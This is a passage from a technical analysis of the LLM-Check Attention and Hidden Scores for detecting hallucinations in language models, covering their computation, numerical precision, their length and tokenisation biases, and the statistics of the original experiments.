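Suppose the first block contains the scores of "ad" with "The" and "Ball", and the second contains its score with itself. After the first block, the maximum is 1 and the sum is 1 + exp(−1) = 1.37. In the second block, the score of 2 becomes the new maximum. The algorithm multiplies the old sum by exp(−1) to get 0.50, then adds 1 for the new score to get 1.50. The log-sum-exp is the maximum plus the logarithm of this sum, or 2 + 0.41 = 2.41, as before.

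FlashAttention discards the individual weights but stores the log-sum-exp of every row. Volodichev and colleagues recover ln a_jj by recomputing the inner product of token j's query and key, scaling it, and subtracting the stored value for row j. This takes one extra inner product per token and head, so the added work grows linearly with the length of the text. Adding up the attention that each token receives would require a second pass over all the scores, because each weight is known only once its row is complete.

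The lookup runs as a separate program on the graphics card after FlashAttention finishes. Volodichev and colleagues apply it only to the rows of the response, whereas the original score averages over the prompt as well. They note that the resulting score is a different feature and that they haven't compared how well the two versions detect hallucinations. Their software also needs the complete response, so it can't yet compute the score token by token during generation.

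They measured the cost on an Nvidia H100, using Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. Most of their figures cover the attention statistics behind five published detectors, one of which is LLM-Check:

| Measurement | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time for Qwen3-8B | Statistics of five detectors | 16% at 2,000 tokens, 1.4% at 35,000 |
| Extra time for Qwen3-0.6B | Statistics of five detectors | About 170% at 2,000 tokens, 6% at 35,000 |
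| Storage for Qwen3-8B | Statistics of five detectors | 22.5 KiB per response token |
| Extra time in one attention layer | Lookups of ln a_jj and the weights on the previous and first tokens | At most 5 percentage points |
| Mean absolute error of ln a_jj | The log-diagonal alone | 0.0000012, against 0.02 with stored matrices |

The Attention Score alone should need fewer resources than the figures for five detectors indicate. Storing one four-byte number for each of the 32 heads in each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would take 4.5 KiB per response token. Two of the five detectors also need the resource-intensive second pass over all the scores.

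The percentages fall with length partly because much of the extra time is fixed. For Qwen3-8B, the software adds about 60 milliseconds to every forward pass, mainly for running Python code and coordinating the CPU and GPU. On five inputs of 90 to 253 tokens, forward-pass time rose from 33 to 108 milliseconds, but the GPU was busy for only 5 milliseconds longer. Better software could remove much of this delay.

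Volodichev and colleagues also compared their method with one that stores the attention weights of one layer at a time. On an input of 7,200 tokens, including a response of 785, storing the weights added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB of memory, while their method added 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB. On inputs of up to 1,000 tokens, processed one at a time, storing the weights was slightly faster, at 1.19 milliseconds per layer against 1.26. These comparisons cover the statistics of all five detectors. Storing the matrices is therefore reasonable for short answers, and the lookup is mainly useful for long documents.

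### Rounding and underflow

A logarithm turns relative errors into absolute ones. If rounding changes a weight a by a small amount δ, its logarithm changes by about δ/a. An error of 0.0005 changes the logarithm of a weight of 0.5 by only 0.001, but it could raise the logarithm of a weight of 0.001 by 0.41 or lower it by 0.69. Typical self-attention weights are below 0.01, so their accuracy matters more for this score than it would for the trace.

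Number formats on graphics cards keep the relative error roughly constant over a wide range, which limits this problem. The bfloat16 (bf16) format has eight significant binary digits, so rounding a weight to it changes the logarithm by at most about 0.004. Volodichev and colleagues attribute the error of their stored matrices to this rounding, but the mean error of 0.02 is too large for that explanation alone. The remaining error probably arises before the softmax, when the comparison scores are rounded. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding can change a score by up to 0.03. The lookup keeps these intermediate values in 32-bit precision, which would avoid both errors.

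An error of 0.02 is small compared with a score of −5, and it makes little difference when the scores of true and false texts are far apart. On the short inputs in the speed test, the mean log-diagonal from the lookup differed from the stored-matrix version by an average of 0.04%.

Underflow, the rounding of a very small number to zero, can cause a much larger error. The smallest positive number in fp16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and weights below about half of that round to zero. A token's weight on itself falls this low when its score with itself is more than about 17 below the log-sum-exp of its row. A single such weight in one head would make the whole Attention Score minus infinity. Underflow is far less likely in bf16, which can represent weights down to about 10⁻³⁸.

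Small weights also lose precision before they round to zero. Near the bottom of its range, fp16 can represent only multiples of 6 × 10⁻⁸. A weight of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ therefore rounds to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which raises its logarithm by 0.18.

One remedy, used by Volodichev and colleagues, is to set a lower limit by replacing any logarithm below ln ε with ln ε, where ε is a small positive constant. The formula in Sriramanan and colleagues' paper has no such limit. The choice of ε affects the result whenever a weight is below ε. In a text of 500 tokens, one weight of zero would contribute −0.028 to a head's average with ε = 10⁻⁶ and −0.055 with ε = 10⁻¹².

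The log-sum-exp form avoids underflow in the weights because it never computes them. If a token's own score is 40 below the log-sum-exp of its row, the subtraction gives a log-weight of −40. Computing the weight first would give about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which fp16 rounds to zero, and the logarithm would then be minus infinity.

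## What the diagonal of an attention matrix can and cannot tell

Treating the Attention Score as evidence about truth assumes that the model processes false text differently from true text, that the difference appears in the attention matrices and their eigenvalues, and that false text raises the average logarithm of those eigenvalues. Sriramanan and colleagues expect the difference to appear in the "pattern of attention maps across different token representations", which suggests the weights that tokens put on one another. Under the causal mask, however, the determinant depends only on the weight that each token puts on itself.

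### Where attention goes

The three-token matrix in the previous section has the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and its score is −0.84. Changing the last row to (0, 0.8, 0.2) leaves the score at −0.84, although the third token now takes nothing from the first and most of its content from the second. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but a tiny positive weight in its place would leave the score the same. If the first token were a name in a source document and the second a word the model had generated, this change would matter a great deal for whether the text stays faithful to its source.

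For a text of 500 tokens, each head has 124,750 attention weights that can vary independently, given that every row sums to 1. Fixing the diagonal weights also fixes the score, but it removes only 499 of these degrees of freedom.

Other detectors use the weights that the Attention Score leaves out. *PAS* (2025) finds that models describing images put significantly more attention on their own earlier output when they name an object that is not in the image than when they name a real one. The method divides each row's total of 1 among the start token, the image, the instructions and the earlier output, and uses the earlier output's share as its score. A shift of 0.3 from the image to the earlier output would not change the Attention Score if the token's weight on itself stayed the same.

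*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) examines the weights just below the diagonal. In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads put more attention on the immediately preceding token in correct answers to TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark, than in incorrect ones. The difference was substantial only for attention to the two preceding tokens.

The Attention Score could register such a change indirectly, because the weights in each row sum to 1. Suppose a head puts 0.5 on the preceding token, 0.01 on the token itself and 0.49 on the rest. If the weight on the preceding token falls to 0.2 and the others keep their proportions, each of the others grows by a factor of 1.6. The self-attention weight becomes 0.016 and its logarithm rises by 0.47. This is one possible explanation for the higher scores that Sriramanan and colleagues report for hallucinations.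 If all the lost attention went to another earlier token instead, the score would not change.

Even a measure based on the whole row may not show where attention goes. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) compares each generated token's row with a row of equal weights, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It averages the result over the generated tokens for each head. The divergence is 0.07 for the row (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and 0.60 for (0, 0.8, 0.2), so it distinguishes these rows even though both have a self-attention weight of 0.2. But it is also 0.07 for (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), because it measures how concentrated the weights are and does not depend on their order.

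*Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) adds information from the columns of the matrix, which hold the attention a token receives from later tokens. The graph Laplacian that Binkowski and colleagues use also includes this attention.

### Eigenvalues and eigenvectors

The eigenvalues of a causal attention matrix are its diagonal entries, so calling the score a spectral analysis adds no information. A diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0.4 and 0.2 has the same eigenvalues as the three-token example, but it would pass nothing between tokens.

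The token Gram matrix behaves differently because it is symmetric. In a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries, so the off-diagonal entries affect the eigenvalues. In the attention example, the squared eigenvalues add up to 1.20 with either last row, while the squared entries add up to 1.90 with the original row and 2.20 with the changed one.

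The redirected attention shows up in the eigenvectors instead. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.4 changes from (0, 2, 3) to (0, 1, 4).

These eigenvectors are generally not orthogonal, although Sriramanan and colleagues ignore them on the grounds that they are. Even for two tokens, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4) has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

A real matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors exactly when it is normal, meaning that multiplying it by its transpose gives the same result in either order. Symmetric matrices are normal, but a triangular matrix is normal only if it is diagonal. A causal attention matrix is triangular and each of its rows sums to 1, so it is normal only if it is the identity matrix, where every token attends only to itself.

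Ignoring the eigenvectors loses information even when they are perpendicular. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have eigenvalues 3 and 1 and perpendicular eigenvectors, but only the second matrix mixes the two coordinates.

### The determinant as a volume factor

Singular values are a better justification for using the determinant. The absolute value of a square matrix's determinant equals the product of its singular values, and it also equals the absolute value of the product of its eigenvalues. The two-token matrix has singular values of 1.186 and 0.337, whose product is 0.4, the same as the product of its eigenvalues.

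Unlike the eigenvalues, the singular values of an attention matrix depend on the weights below the diagonal:

| Last row of the three-token matrix | Eigenvalues | Singular values | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.312, 0.393, 0.155 | 0.08 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.2) | 1, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.205, 0.862, 0.077 | 0.08 |

Redirecting the attention more than doubles the middle singular value and halves the smallest, but their product does not change. A detector that kept the singular values separate would have some information about where attention goes. But it would need a full decomposition of every matrix, which is slower than reading the diagonal.

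The determinant is thus the factor by which the matrix scales volumes. The three-token matrix shrinks them to 8% of their original size with either choice of last row. The Hidden Score also measures a volume, which suggests a link between the two scores.

### How mixing changes the Hidden Score

The link follows from elementary algebra and is not a result from the LLM-Check paper. Suppose a layer did nothing except replace each token's vector with the weighted sum of the vectors it attends to. The columns of H are the token vectors, so the new matrix would be HAᵀ, and its Gram matrix would be

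G′ = (HAᵀ)ᵀ(HAᵀ) = A(HᵀH)Aᵀ = AGAᵀ

The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, and A and its transpose have the same determinant. Therefore

ln det G′ = ln det G + 2 ln det A

The log-determinant of the token Gram matrix changes by exactly twice the log-determinant of the attention matrix. After division by the number of tokens, the Hidden Score changes by twice the head's Attention Score.

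The same relation holds for each token. A token's contribution to the Hidden Score depends on r_j, the distance from its vector to the span of the earlier vectors. Mixing scales the token's own vector by its self-attention weight a_jj and adds only vectors that already lie in that span, so it multiplies r_j by a_jj.

The three hidden states used to illustrate the Hidden Score, (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.1), show this directly:

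| Token | Vector after mixing | Distance before | Self-attention weight | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (1.6, 0.4, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (1.5, 0.5, 0.02) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The determinant of the Gram matrix falls from 0.04 to 0.000256, and the Hidden Score falls from −1.07 to −2.76. With the changed last row, the third vector would be (1, 1, 0.02), which is very different but still 0.02 from the span of the first two.

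In this simplified layer, a high Attention Score means the token vectors keep more of their volume. This would help explain why Yeats and colleagues associate hallucinations with high values of both scores. But a real layer does several other things that weaken the link considerably.

The largest difference is the residual connection, which adds the attention component's output to the incoming vector instead of replacing that vector. This addition multiplies each r_j by 1 + a_jj. At a typical self-attention weight of 0.007, it raises a token's contribution to the log-determinant by 0.014, whereas replacement would lower the contribution by 9.92. Doubling the weight to 0.014 would raise the contribution by 1.39 under replacement but by only 0.014 with the residual connection. The Attention Score is highly sensitive to differences between very small weights, but these differences hardly affect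 the volume when the layer keeps the original vectors.

An attention head mixes value vectors, not the hidden states used in this calculation. In Llama-2-7B, each head's value vectors have 128 entries, and an output projection maps the mixed vectors back to 4,096 dimensions. The exact relation holds for the value vectors before and after mixing, but with more than 128 tokens both Gram determinants are zero. Once the layer adds the projected result to the original hidden states, the determinant no longer splits into a factor for attention and a factor for the vectors.

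A layer also adds the outputs of many heads, and the determinant of a sum cannot be computed from the determinants of its parts alone. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors, and the feedforward network changes them again. The algebra therefore gives the Attention Score a clear geometric meaning inside one idealised head, but it does not predict how the Hidden Score changes between layers of a real model.

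### Locating an error in the text

Both scores are sums over tokens divided by a count, and under the causal mask a new token does not change the terms of earlier tokens, so a program can update the scores as the model processes each token. If the three-token example gained a fourth token with a self-attention weight of 0.05, the sum of logarithms would fall by 3.00 and the score would fall from −0.84 to −1.38.

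Updating the Hidden Score for each new token takes one more step of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. For the 500th token in Llama-2-7B, that step involves about four million multiplications in one layer. Updating the Attention Score takes one logarithm per head.

The individual terms can also show where a text goes wrong, which the average tends to hide. Sriramanan and colleagues address this problem for entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. They average it over short overlapping windows and keep the highest value, so that a long correct passage does not dilute a short error. The same method would work for the terms of the Attention Score.

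The paper illustrates the token terms with two responses to the same prompt, one truthful and one with inserted errors. The token values given earlier for "The Ballad of Big Al" come from the truthful response. The table gives the mean of the published token values for each phrase. The paper's own means for the last two truthful phrases are slightly different, at −6.60 and −5.91.

| Phrase with an error | Mean | Truthful phrase | Mean |
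|---|---|---|---|
| The Song of Big Al | −5.42 | The Ballad of Big Al | −5.85 |
| The National Geographic Channel | −5.83 | The Discovery Channel | −6.65 |
| Tyrannosaurus specimen called "Big Al". The | −5.62 | Allosaurus specimen called "Big Al". The story | −5.89 |

All three phrases with errors have higher means, but the increase is not always on the wrong word. The five tokens of the false name, "Tyrannosaurus", average −5.57, slightly lower than the −5.41 of the three tokens of the true name, "Allosaurus". The phrase with the error has a higher mean because of the eight tokens that follow the name in both versions, from "spec" to "The". Each of these is higher in the false version, and they average −5.65 there, compared with −6.18 in the true one. Sriramanan and colleagues also note that the values rise on the tokens immediately after the error. A detector that marked only the highest-scoring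 tokens could therefore miss the error and flag the correct words after it.

Finding an error without a truthful copy for comparison is harder. The values within "The National Geographic Channel" span 2.94, from −7.40 to −4.46, while the phrase means in the table differ by less than 1. Ordinary differences between words could easily hide an effect of this size. In a text of 500 tokens, the increase on the eight tokens after "Tyrannosaurus" would raise the overall score by less than 0.01.

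Sriramanan and colleagues also plot the running sum of the differences between the two responses. The sum stays positive throughout, though it does not rise steadily. Because an early increase stays in the total, the sum can remain positive even when some later tokens do not score higher. Locating an error therefore requires looking at where the sum rises.

A model predicts token j from position j − 1, whose attention row ends at token j − 1. It computes a_jj and token j's hidden state, which contributes to the Hidden Score, only after it has produced token j and received it as input. During generation, any warning about "Song" would therefore come at least one step after the model produced the word.

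Perplexity uses the probability the model gave a token before reading it. A self-attention weight instead describes how the model processes a token already in the text, so it doesn't directly measure how uncertain the model was when choosing that token.

### From self-attention to truth

The paired responses differ in both wording and truth, so comparing them cannot show which difference raised the score. The prompt asks for an article based on several references, and the first contains the title "The Ballad of Big Al". When the response repeats the correct title, the title's tokens can attend to their earlier copies in the prompt, which would lower their self-attention weights. The word "Song" has no earlier copy in that title. If this explains the difference, the score detects departures from the prompt's wording. An accurate paraphrase would then raise the score, while a false statement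 copied from the references would not. Comparing the truthful response with an accurate paraphrase of it would help show whether wording or truth affects the score.

The algebra also doesn't determine whether a high or a low score indicates hallucination. Yeats and colleagues informally describe the Attention Score as a measure of how much each token attends to itself, and present its link with hallucination as an experimental finding. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* starts from the opposite idea, that dispersed attention reflects weak belief. But a low self-attention weight does not imply dispersed attention. For the third token in a sequence, the attention rows (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2) both have 0.2 on the diagonal, although the first is spread out and the second is concentrated on one earlier token.

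That paper tested its version of the score on long reasoning answers about internet protocol standards. It labelled hallucinations by checking whether repeated answers agreed and by comparing them with the standards. The AUROC was 0.459, with a reported spread of 0.071. Reversing the score's direction would give 0.541. Both values are within that spread of chance (0.5), so the result supports neither interpretation.

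## How length, position, prompt and tokenisation move the scores

Sriramanan and colleagues divide each log-determinant by the number of tokens to remove its "explicit dependence on input-length". They call this a key advantage over measures such as the negative log-likelihood, which has no such correction. The division stops the score from growing simply because a longer text has more terms to add up, but it does not correct for terms that shrink later in the text. Self-attention weights can be expected to shrink in this way, because the tenth token divides its attention among ten tokens and the 1,000th among 1,000.

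### Uniform attention as a baseline

If a head spread its attention evenly, token j would put a weight of 1/j on itself and on every earlier token. The Attention Score would then depend only on the length of the text:

Attention Score = −(1/m) ln (1 × 2 × … × m) ≈ 1 − ln m

The approximation comes from Stirling's formula and is close for long texts.

| Tokens in the text | Attention Score with uniform attention |
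|---|---|
| 10 | −1.51 |
| 100 | −3.64 |
| 200 | −4.32 |
| 1,000 | −5.91 |
| 2,000 | −6.60 |

Doubling a long text lowers the score by about 0.69, the logarithm of 2, whether the text is true or false.

Volodichev and colleagues tested their software on random queries and keys, which gave nearly uniform attention, and on real inputs to Qwen3-8B, where some heads concentrated their attention on a few tokens. When attention is not uniform, a head's score can change quite differently as a text grows. A head that spreads its attention evenly over only the latest 20 tokens gives each token a self-attention weight of 1/20 from the 20th token onwards, so its score levels off near −3.00. If a head's self-attention weights fall in proportion to 1/√j, its score drops by about 0.35 each time the text doubles in length. The effect of length on the score therefore has to be measured, and it may differ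 between heads.

Sriramanan and colleagues state that hallucinated responses also score higher when they differ in length from the truthful ones, but they give no figures for this and don't plot the score against length. They report mean Attention Scores for three data sources within FAVA-Annotation: −4.97 for instruction-following prompts, −4.94 for Open Assistant and −5.12 for WebNLG. They take the similarity of these means as evidence that the score is consistent across domains. Uniform attention would produce the same three values for texts of about 388, 376 and 451 tokens, so a 20% difference in length could account for the entire spread. Without the lengths of the texts, we can't tell from these means whether the score depends on length.

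### When length is related to the label

Length affects the AUROC only if hallucinated and correct texts tend to differ in length. They might on FAVA-Annotation, because one error makes a whole passage count as hallucinated. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence passages would count as hallucinated, compared with 65% of ten-sentence passages. Hallucinated passages would then be longer on average, and they would score lower if attention were uniform. Since LLM-Check treats high scores as a sign of hallucination, length would make the Attention Score look worse than it is. Length would make the score look better on a benchmark where the false answers were shorter.

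Scoring a passage sentence by sentence creates a similar problem with position. In one experiment, Sriramanan and colleagues used the SelfCheckGPT dataset of 1,908 labelled sentences from biographies written by GPT-3. Because a single sentence is hard to judge without context, they ran the model on each sentence together with the ones before it, so the scored text grows through the passage. Under uniform attention, the score would be −2.97 for a first sentence that brings the total to 50 tokens and −4.54 for a later sentence that brings it to 250. If errors were more common in some parts of the biographies than in others, this difference would affect the measured detection performance.

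One simple check is to compute the AUROC of the token count alone. If the count separates the labels about as well as the Attention Score does, the score may be detecting length. Volodichev and colleagues made a comparable check for wording on HaluBench, a benchmark of answers to questions about supplied documents. Before they filtered the data, a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.84. Its only input was the answers, so it must have relied on their surface features.

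Another option is to correct each term for its position. Volodichev and colleagues do this for attention entropy, which measures how evenly a token spreads its attention. They divide each token's entropy by its maximum possible value, the logarithm of the number of tokens it can attend to. They do not correct the logarithm of the self-attention weight in this way. A similar correction would add ln j to ln a_jj, which compares the weight with an even share. Uniform attention would then score 0 at every length. But this would overcorrect the head that attends only to the latest 20 tokens, and its score would rise as the text grew.

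### Which tokens the average covers

As printed, both LLM-Check formulas average over all m tokens of the prompt and the response. Under the causal mask, the attention row of a prompt token depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt therefore have the same prompt terms, so any difference in their totals comes from the responses.

Including the prompt dilutes that difference. If the response makes up 100 of 600 tokens, raising each of its log-weights by 0.43 raises the score of the whole text by only 0.07. Under uniform attention, adding about 45 tokens to the text would cancel this increase. When the prompts differ, their terms also add variation unrelated to the response. The prompt terms could at most indicate that a question is difficult, not whether a particular answer is wrong.

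Averaging only over the response removes the dilution, but the prompt still affects the score because its tokens take some of the attention that would otherwise go to response tokens. The table shows this effect for a 100-token response under uniform attention.

| Prompt length | Average over the response | Average over the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | −4.57 | −4.03 |
| 500 tokens | −6.31 | −5.40 |

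The longer prompt lowers the response-only score by 1.74 and the whole-text score by 1.37, so in this baseline, leaving out the prompt rows makes the score more sensitive to prompt length. If a system retrieves a different number of documents for each question, one threshold may not suit all its prompts.

Volodichev and colleagues leave out the prompt rows so that a long prompt does not dominate the average. In the LLM-Check paper, the formulas for perplexity and entropy cover only the response, while those for the Hidden Score and the Attention Score cover the whole text. As defined there, the Attention Score and perplexity therefore differ in the text they cover as well as in the kind of signal they use. The released code may not use the same spans as the printed formulas, so anyone reproducing the published results would need to check the code first.

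LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty measures, implements the Attention Score differently in *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score*. It uses the whole text by default but can use only the generated tokens. It averages over heads but sums over tokens without dividing by their number. Under uniform attention, the sum would be −364 for 100 tokens and −5,912 for 1,000, so length would largely determine the result.

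LM-Polygraph also reverses the sign, so lower self-attention gives a higher uncertainty value. Because LLM-Check links hallucinations with higher self-attention, the two programs would rank two texts of equal length in opposite orders. Results from LM-Polygraph's default settings therefore do not directly test the score that Sriramanan and colleagues defined.

### Length and prompt in the Hidden Score

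Length affects the Hidden Score through r_j, the distance from token j's vector to the span of all earlier vectors. Adding vectors never shrinks that span, so the same vector would contribute the same amount or less after a longer text.

Random unit vectors give a rough baseline for this effect. In d dimensions, the expected squared distance for token j is 1 − (j − 1)/d. With the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B, the Hidden Score would be about −0.01 for 100 tokens and −0.13 for 1,000. The effect would be larger if hidden states varied along fewer directions. With 1,024 directions, the scores would be about −0.05 and −0.91.

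Removing the prompt from the Attention Score means omitting the prompt's diagonal entries, which leaves the response's entries unchanged. Removing it from the Hidden Score can mean either keeping only the response tokens' contributions or computing a new volume from the response vectors alone.

Suppose the first of the three hidden states used earlier, (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0.1), belongs to the prompt and the other two to the response. The response vectors' contributions, measured from the span that includes the prompt, are 0 and −4.61, which average −2.30. The two response vectors alone have a Gram determinant of 0.02 and a Hidden Score of −1.96. The first method accounts for how much of the response already lies in the span of the prompt's vectors, which may matter when the response should stay close to a source document. The second does not, although the response's hidden states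 still carry information from the prompt.

### How attention sinks lower the diagonal

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. It is usually the first token of the text, often a special marker that opens every sequence. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) describes sinks as a way for models to avoid mixing token vectors too much. The weights in each attention row must sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. But many sinks have small value vectors, so attending to them adds little to the head's output.

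A sink reduces every later token's attention to itself, because a high comparison score with the sink raises the log-sum-exp of that token's row. If the sink receives a share s of the attention and the other weights keep their proportions, each of those weights is multiplied by 1 − s.

| Share taken by the sink | Change in ln a_jj |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.90 | −2.30 |
| 0.95 | −3.00 |
| 0.99 | −4.61 |

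A sink that took the same share of attention in every text would shift all the scores by almost the same amount and leave the AUROC nearly unchanged. Differences in that share between texts can matter a great deal, especially when the sink is already strong. Raising the share from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the self-attention terms by 0.69, as much as doubling the length of a text with uniform attention, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.55 lowers them by only 0.11. In a head with a strong sink, the Attention Score may therefore depend mainly on small changes in the sink's share.

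Binkowski and colleagues argue on similar grounds that the Attention Score depends on sinks. When later tokens attend heavily to one token, less attention remains for the diagonal, and the log-determinant tends to fall. But the sink's share can also come from other earlier tokens, which leaves the diagonal unchanged. Each row sums to 1, so if a sink receives 0.90 of a token's attention, the token's self-attention weight is at most 0.10. The typical weight is already about 0.007, so this limit alone is little help in predicting the score.

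The same paper connects sinks to three other attention-based detectors. It defines a token's sink score as the average attention it receives from itself and later tokens. The connection is closest for the graph Laplacian that Binkowski and colleagues used in 2025, whose eigenvalues equal the sink scores minus the self-attention weights. Lookback Lens, which compares attention to the prompt with attention to the generated text, is related to sinks only because more attention to a sink leaves less for other tokens. TOHA treats attention as a network in which a high weight means a short distance, and measures the shortest set of links that connects the response to the prompt. Sinks tend to appear in that set because many tokens attend to them strongly.

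These relationships led the researchers to build SinkProbe, a classifier trained on each head's largest sink scores, which usually outperformed the other attention-based detectors they tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, the strongest sink was almost always in the prompt and was typically the opening marker. The second strongest was also usually in the prompt, but the weaker a sink was, the more likely it was to be in the answer, especially for GSM8K's arithmetic problems. A sink in the prompt can still be useful for distinguishing texts, because the attention it receives from response tokens can vary with the response.

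A low self-attention weight can occur in two different cases. If most of the attention goes to a sink with a small value vector, the head contributes little to the token's new hidden state, but if it goes to a token with a large value vector, that token can dominate the head's output. The Attention Score doesn't use value vectors, so it can't distinguish between these cases. The SinkProbe classifier relied more on sinks with large value vectors, although the researchers say this doesn't establish a causal link.

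### Tokenisation and the "Big Al" example

The two "Big Al" responses have the same total number of tokens, so length doesn't affect the comparison, as Sriramanan and colleagues point out. The false title saves two tokens because it appears twice and uses "Song", which takes one token, instead of "Ballad", which takes two. "Tyrannosaurus" adds those two tokens back because it takes five, while "Allosaurus" takes three.

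The totals match, but the phrases do not line up token by token, so their means partly compare different word fragments. The table separates the tokens that appear in both versions of each phrase. Each gap is the false version's value minus the true version's, calculated from the published token values.

| Phrases compared | Gap between phrase means | Tokens in both versions | Gap on those tokens |
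|---|---|---|---|
| The Song / The Ballad of Big Al | 0.43 | The, of, Big, Al | 0.43 |
| The National Geographic / The Discovery Channel | 0.82 | The, Channel | 0.46 |
| Tyrannosaurus / Allosaurus phrase | 0.28 | osa, urus and the eight tokens after the name | 0.47 |

The false versions still score higher when only shared tokens are counted, so the differing tokens can't explain the whole effect, though they explain much of the variation between the phrases. In the second pair, the names have no tokens in common and account for nearly three quarters of the total difference. The gaps on shared tokens vary much less, but each is based on two to ten tokens from a single pair of responses.

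Individual fragments also noticeably affect the scores, so the way the text is divided can change the result without changing what the text claims. The "n" inside "Tyrannosaurus" scores −6.60. Without it, the false name would average −5.31, which is higher than the −5.41 for "Allosaurus" instead of lower. The truthful phrase also has an extra word at the end, "story", which raises its mean from −5.97 to −5.89.

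Token position can't explain the gaps, because different splits move some later words by only one or two places, and under uniform attention one place changes a log-weight by about 0.003 near the 350th token. Across texts of different lengths, however, the baseline effect can be as large as these gaps. A difference of 0.28 corresponds to a text 32% longer, 0.43 to one 54% longer, and 0.82 to one about 2.3 times as long. The gaps are differences within short phrases, and averaging over a whole response would shrink them unless most of its tokens changed in the same way.

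Tokenisation also makes scores harder to compare between models. If attention were uniform, a tokeniser that split the same text into 20% more tokens would lower the Attention Score by about 0.18. Tokenisers often split rare names and technical terms into several fragments, and each fragment counts as much in the average as a whole common word.

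## The experiments in the paper that introduced the scores

In 2024, Sriramanan and colleagues tested the two scores on four labelled text datasets, using three open chat models (Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B). They report AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance.

| Dataset | Texts in the test | References in the prompt | What counts as hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Annotation | 334 passages, half hallucinated | No | A passage with any annotated error |
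| RAGTruth summaries | Balanced sets from five models | Yes | A summary with any annotated error |
| FAVA training data | 250 pairs of passages | Yes | The version with inserted errors |
| SelfCheckGPT | 1,908 sentences, 1,392 hallucinated | No | A sentence annotated as hallucinated |

### Results on FAVA-Annotation

*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (2024) introduced this benchmark, along with FAVA, a system that finds and corrects errors. Sriramanan and colleagues used 167 passages with errors and 167 without, and gave the models no reference documents. The table shows the AUROC of their two scores, each at its best layer, and of three scores based on output probabilities. Entropy is calculated over the 50 most likely next tokens, and window entropy is the highest average entropy over any short stretch of text.

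| Score | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | 72.34 (layer 21) | 71.69 (layer 19) | 68.19 (layer 23) |
| Hidden Score | 58.44 (layer 20) | 58.22 (layer 15) | 57.10 (layer 15) |
| Window entropy | 56.90 | 55.24 | 56.90 |
| Entropy | 53.80 | 52.29 | 53.80 |
| Perplexity | 53.22 | 53.96 | 53.22 |

The Attention Score leads the Hidden Score by at least 11 points with every model. The Hidden Score is at most 3 points ahead of window entropy.

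With Llama-2-7B, INSIDE reached 59.03, the FAVA model 53.29 and SelfCheckGPT 50.08. Self-Prompt, which prompts the model to judge whether the text is true, reached 50.30. The Attention Score is well above all four, but the test did not suit some of them. INSIDE compared 20 new GPT-3 responses to each prompt, while the label belonged to a different, fixed response. If GPT-3 consistently gave the right answer, INSIDE's score would indicate no problem even when the labelled response was wrong.

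SelfCheckGPT performed best in its original paper with GPT-3 as the judge, but Sriramanan and colleagues used Llama-2-7B. They also suggest that it works less well when its sentence scores are combined into one score per passage. The full FAVA system retrieves documents and checks the text against them. Sriramanan and colleagues describe using only its fine-tuned language model and list it as needing no retrieval, so their FAVA result may understate what the full system can do.

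Classifiers trained on the hidden states of Llama-2-7B reached 55.76 at layer 20 and 56.52 at layer 30. These poor results could simply reflect a shortage of training data, since each hidden state has 4,096 entries and fewer than 250 passages were left for training after about 100 were reserved for testing. Using logistic regression to combine the single-pass scores brought no appreciable gain over the Attention Score alone.

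### Sampling error

Sriramanan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, explaining in the conference's checklist that their computations are deterministic, so a rerun on the same data gives the same values. But a different set of 334 passages would give a different AUROC, and the standard error estimates how much the AUROC would typically vary from one such set to another.

For a score unrelated to the labels, with n hallucinated and n correct texts, the standard error is

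√((2n + 1) / (12n²))

With n = 167, this standard error is 3.2 percentage points. The Hanley–McNeil formula, commonly used to approximate the standard error at other AUROC values, gives 2.8 points for Llama-2-7B's Attention Score and 3.1 for its Hidden Score. The 95% intervals are 66.9 to 77.8 for the Attention Score and 52.3 to 64.5 for the Hidden Score.

The next table compares the gaps in AUROC between methods with their standard errors, which assume that the AUROC values are independent. The true standard errors may be smaller, because all the methods ran on the same passages and their errors probably cancel in part. Calculating them would require the scores for every passage.

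| Comparison with Llama-2-7B | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Score minus Hidden Score | 13.9 | 4.2 |
| Attention Score minus INSIDE | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| Hidden Score minus perplexity | 5.2 | 4.4 |
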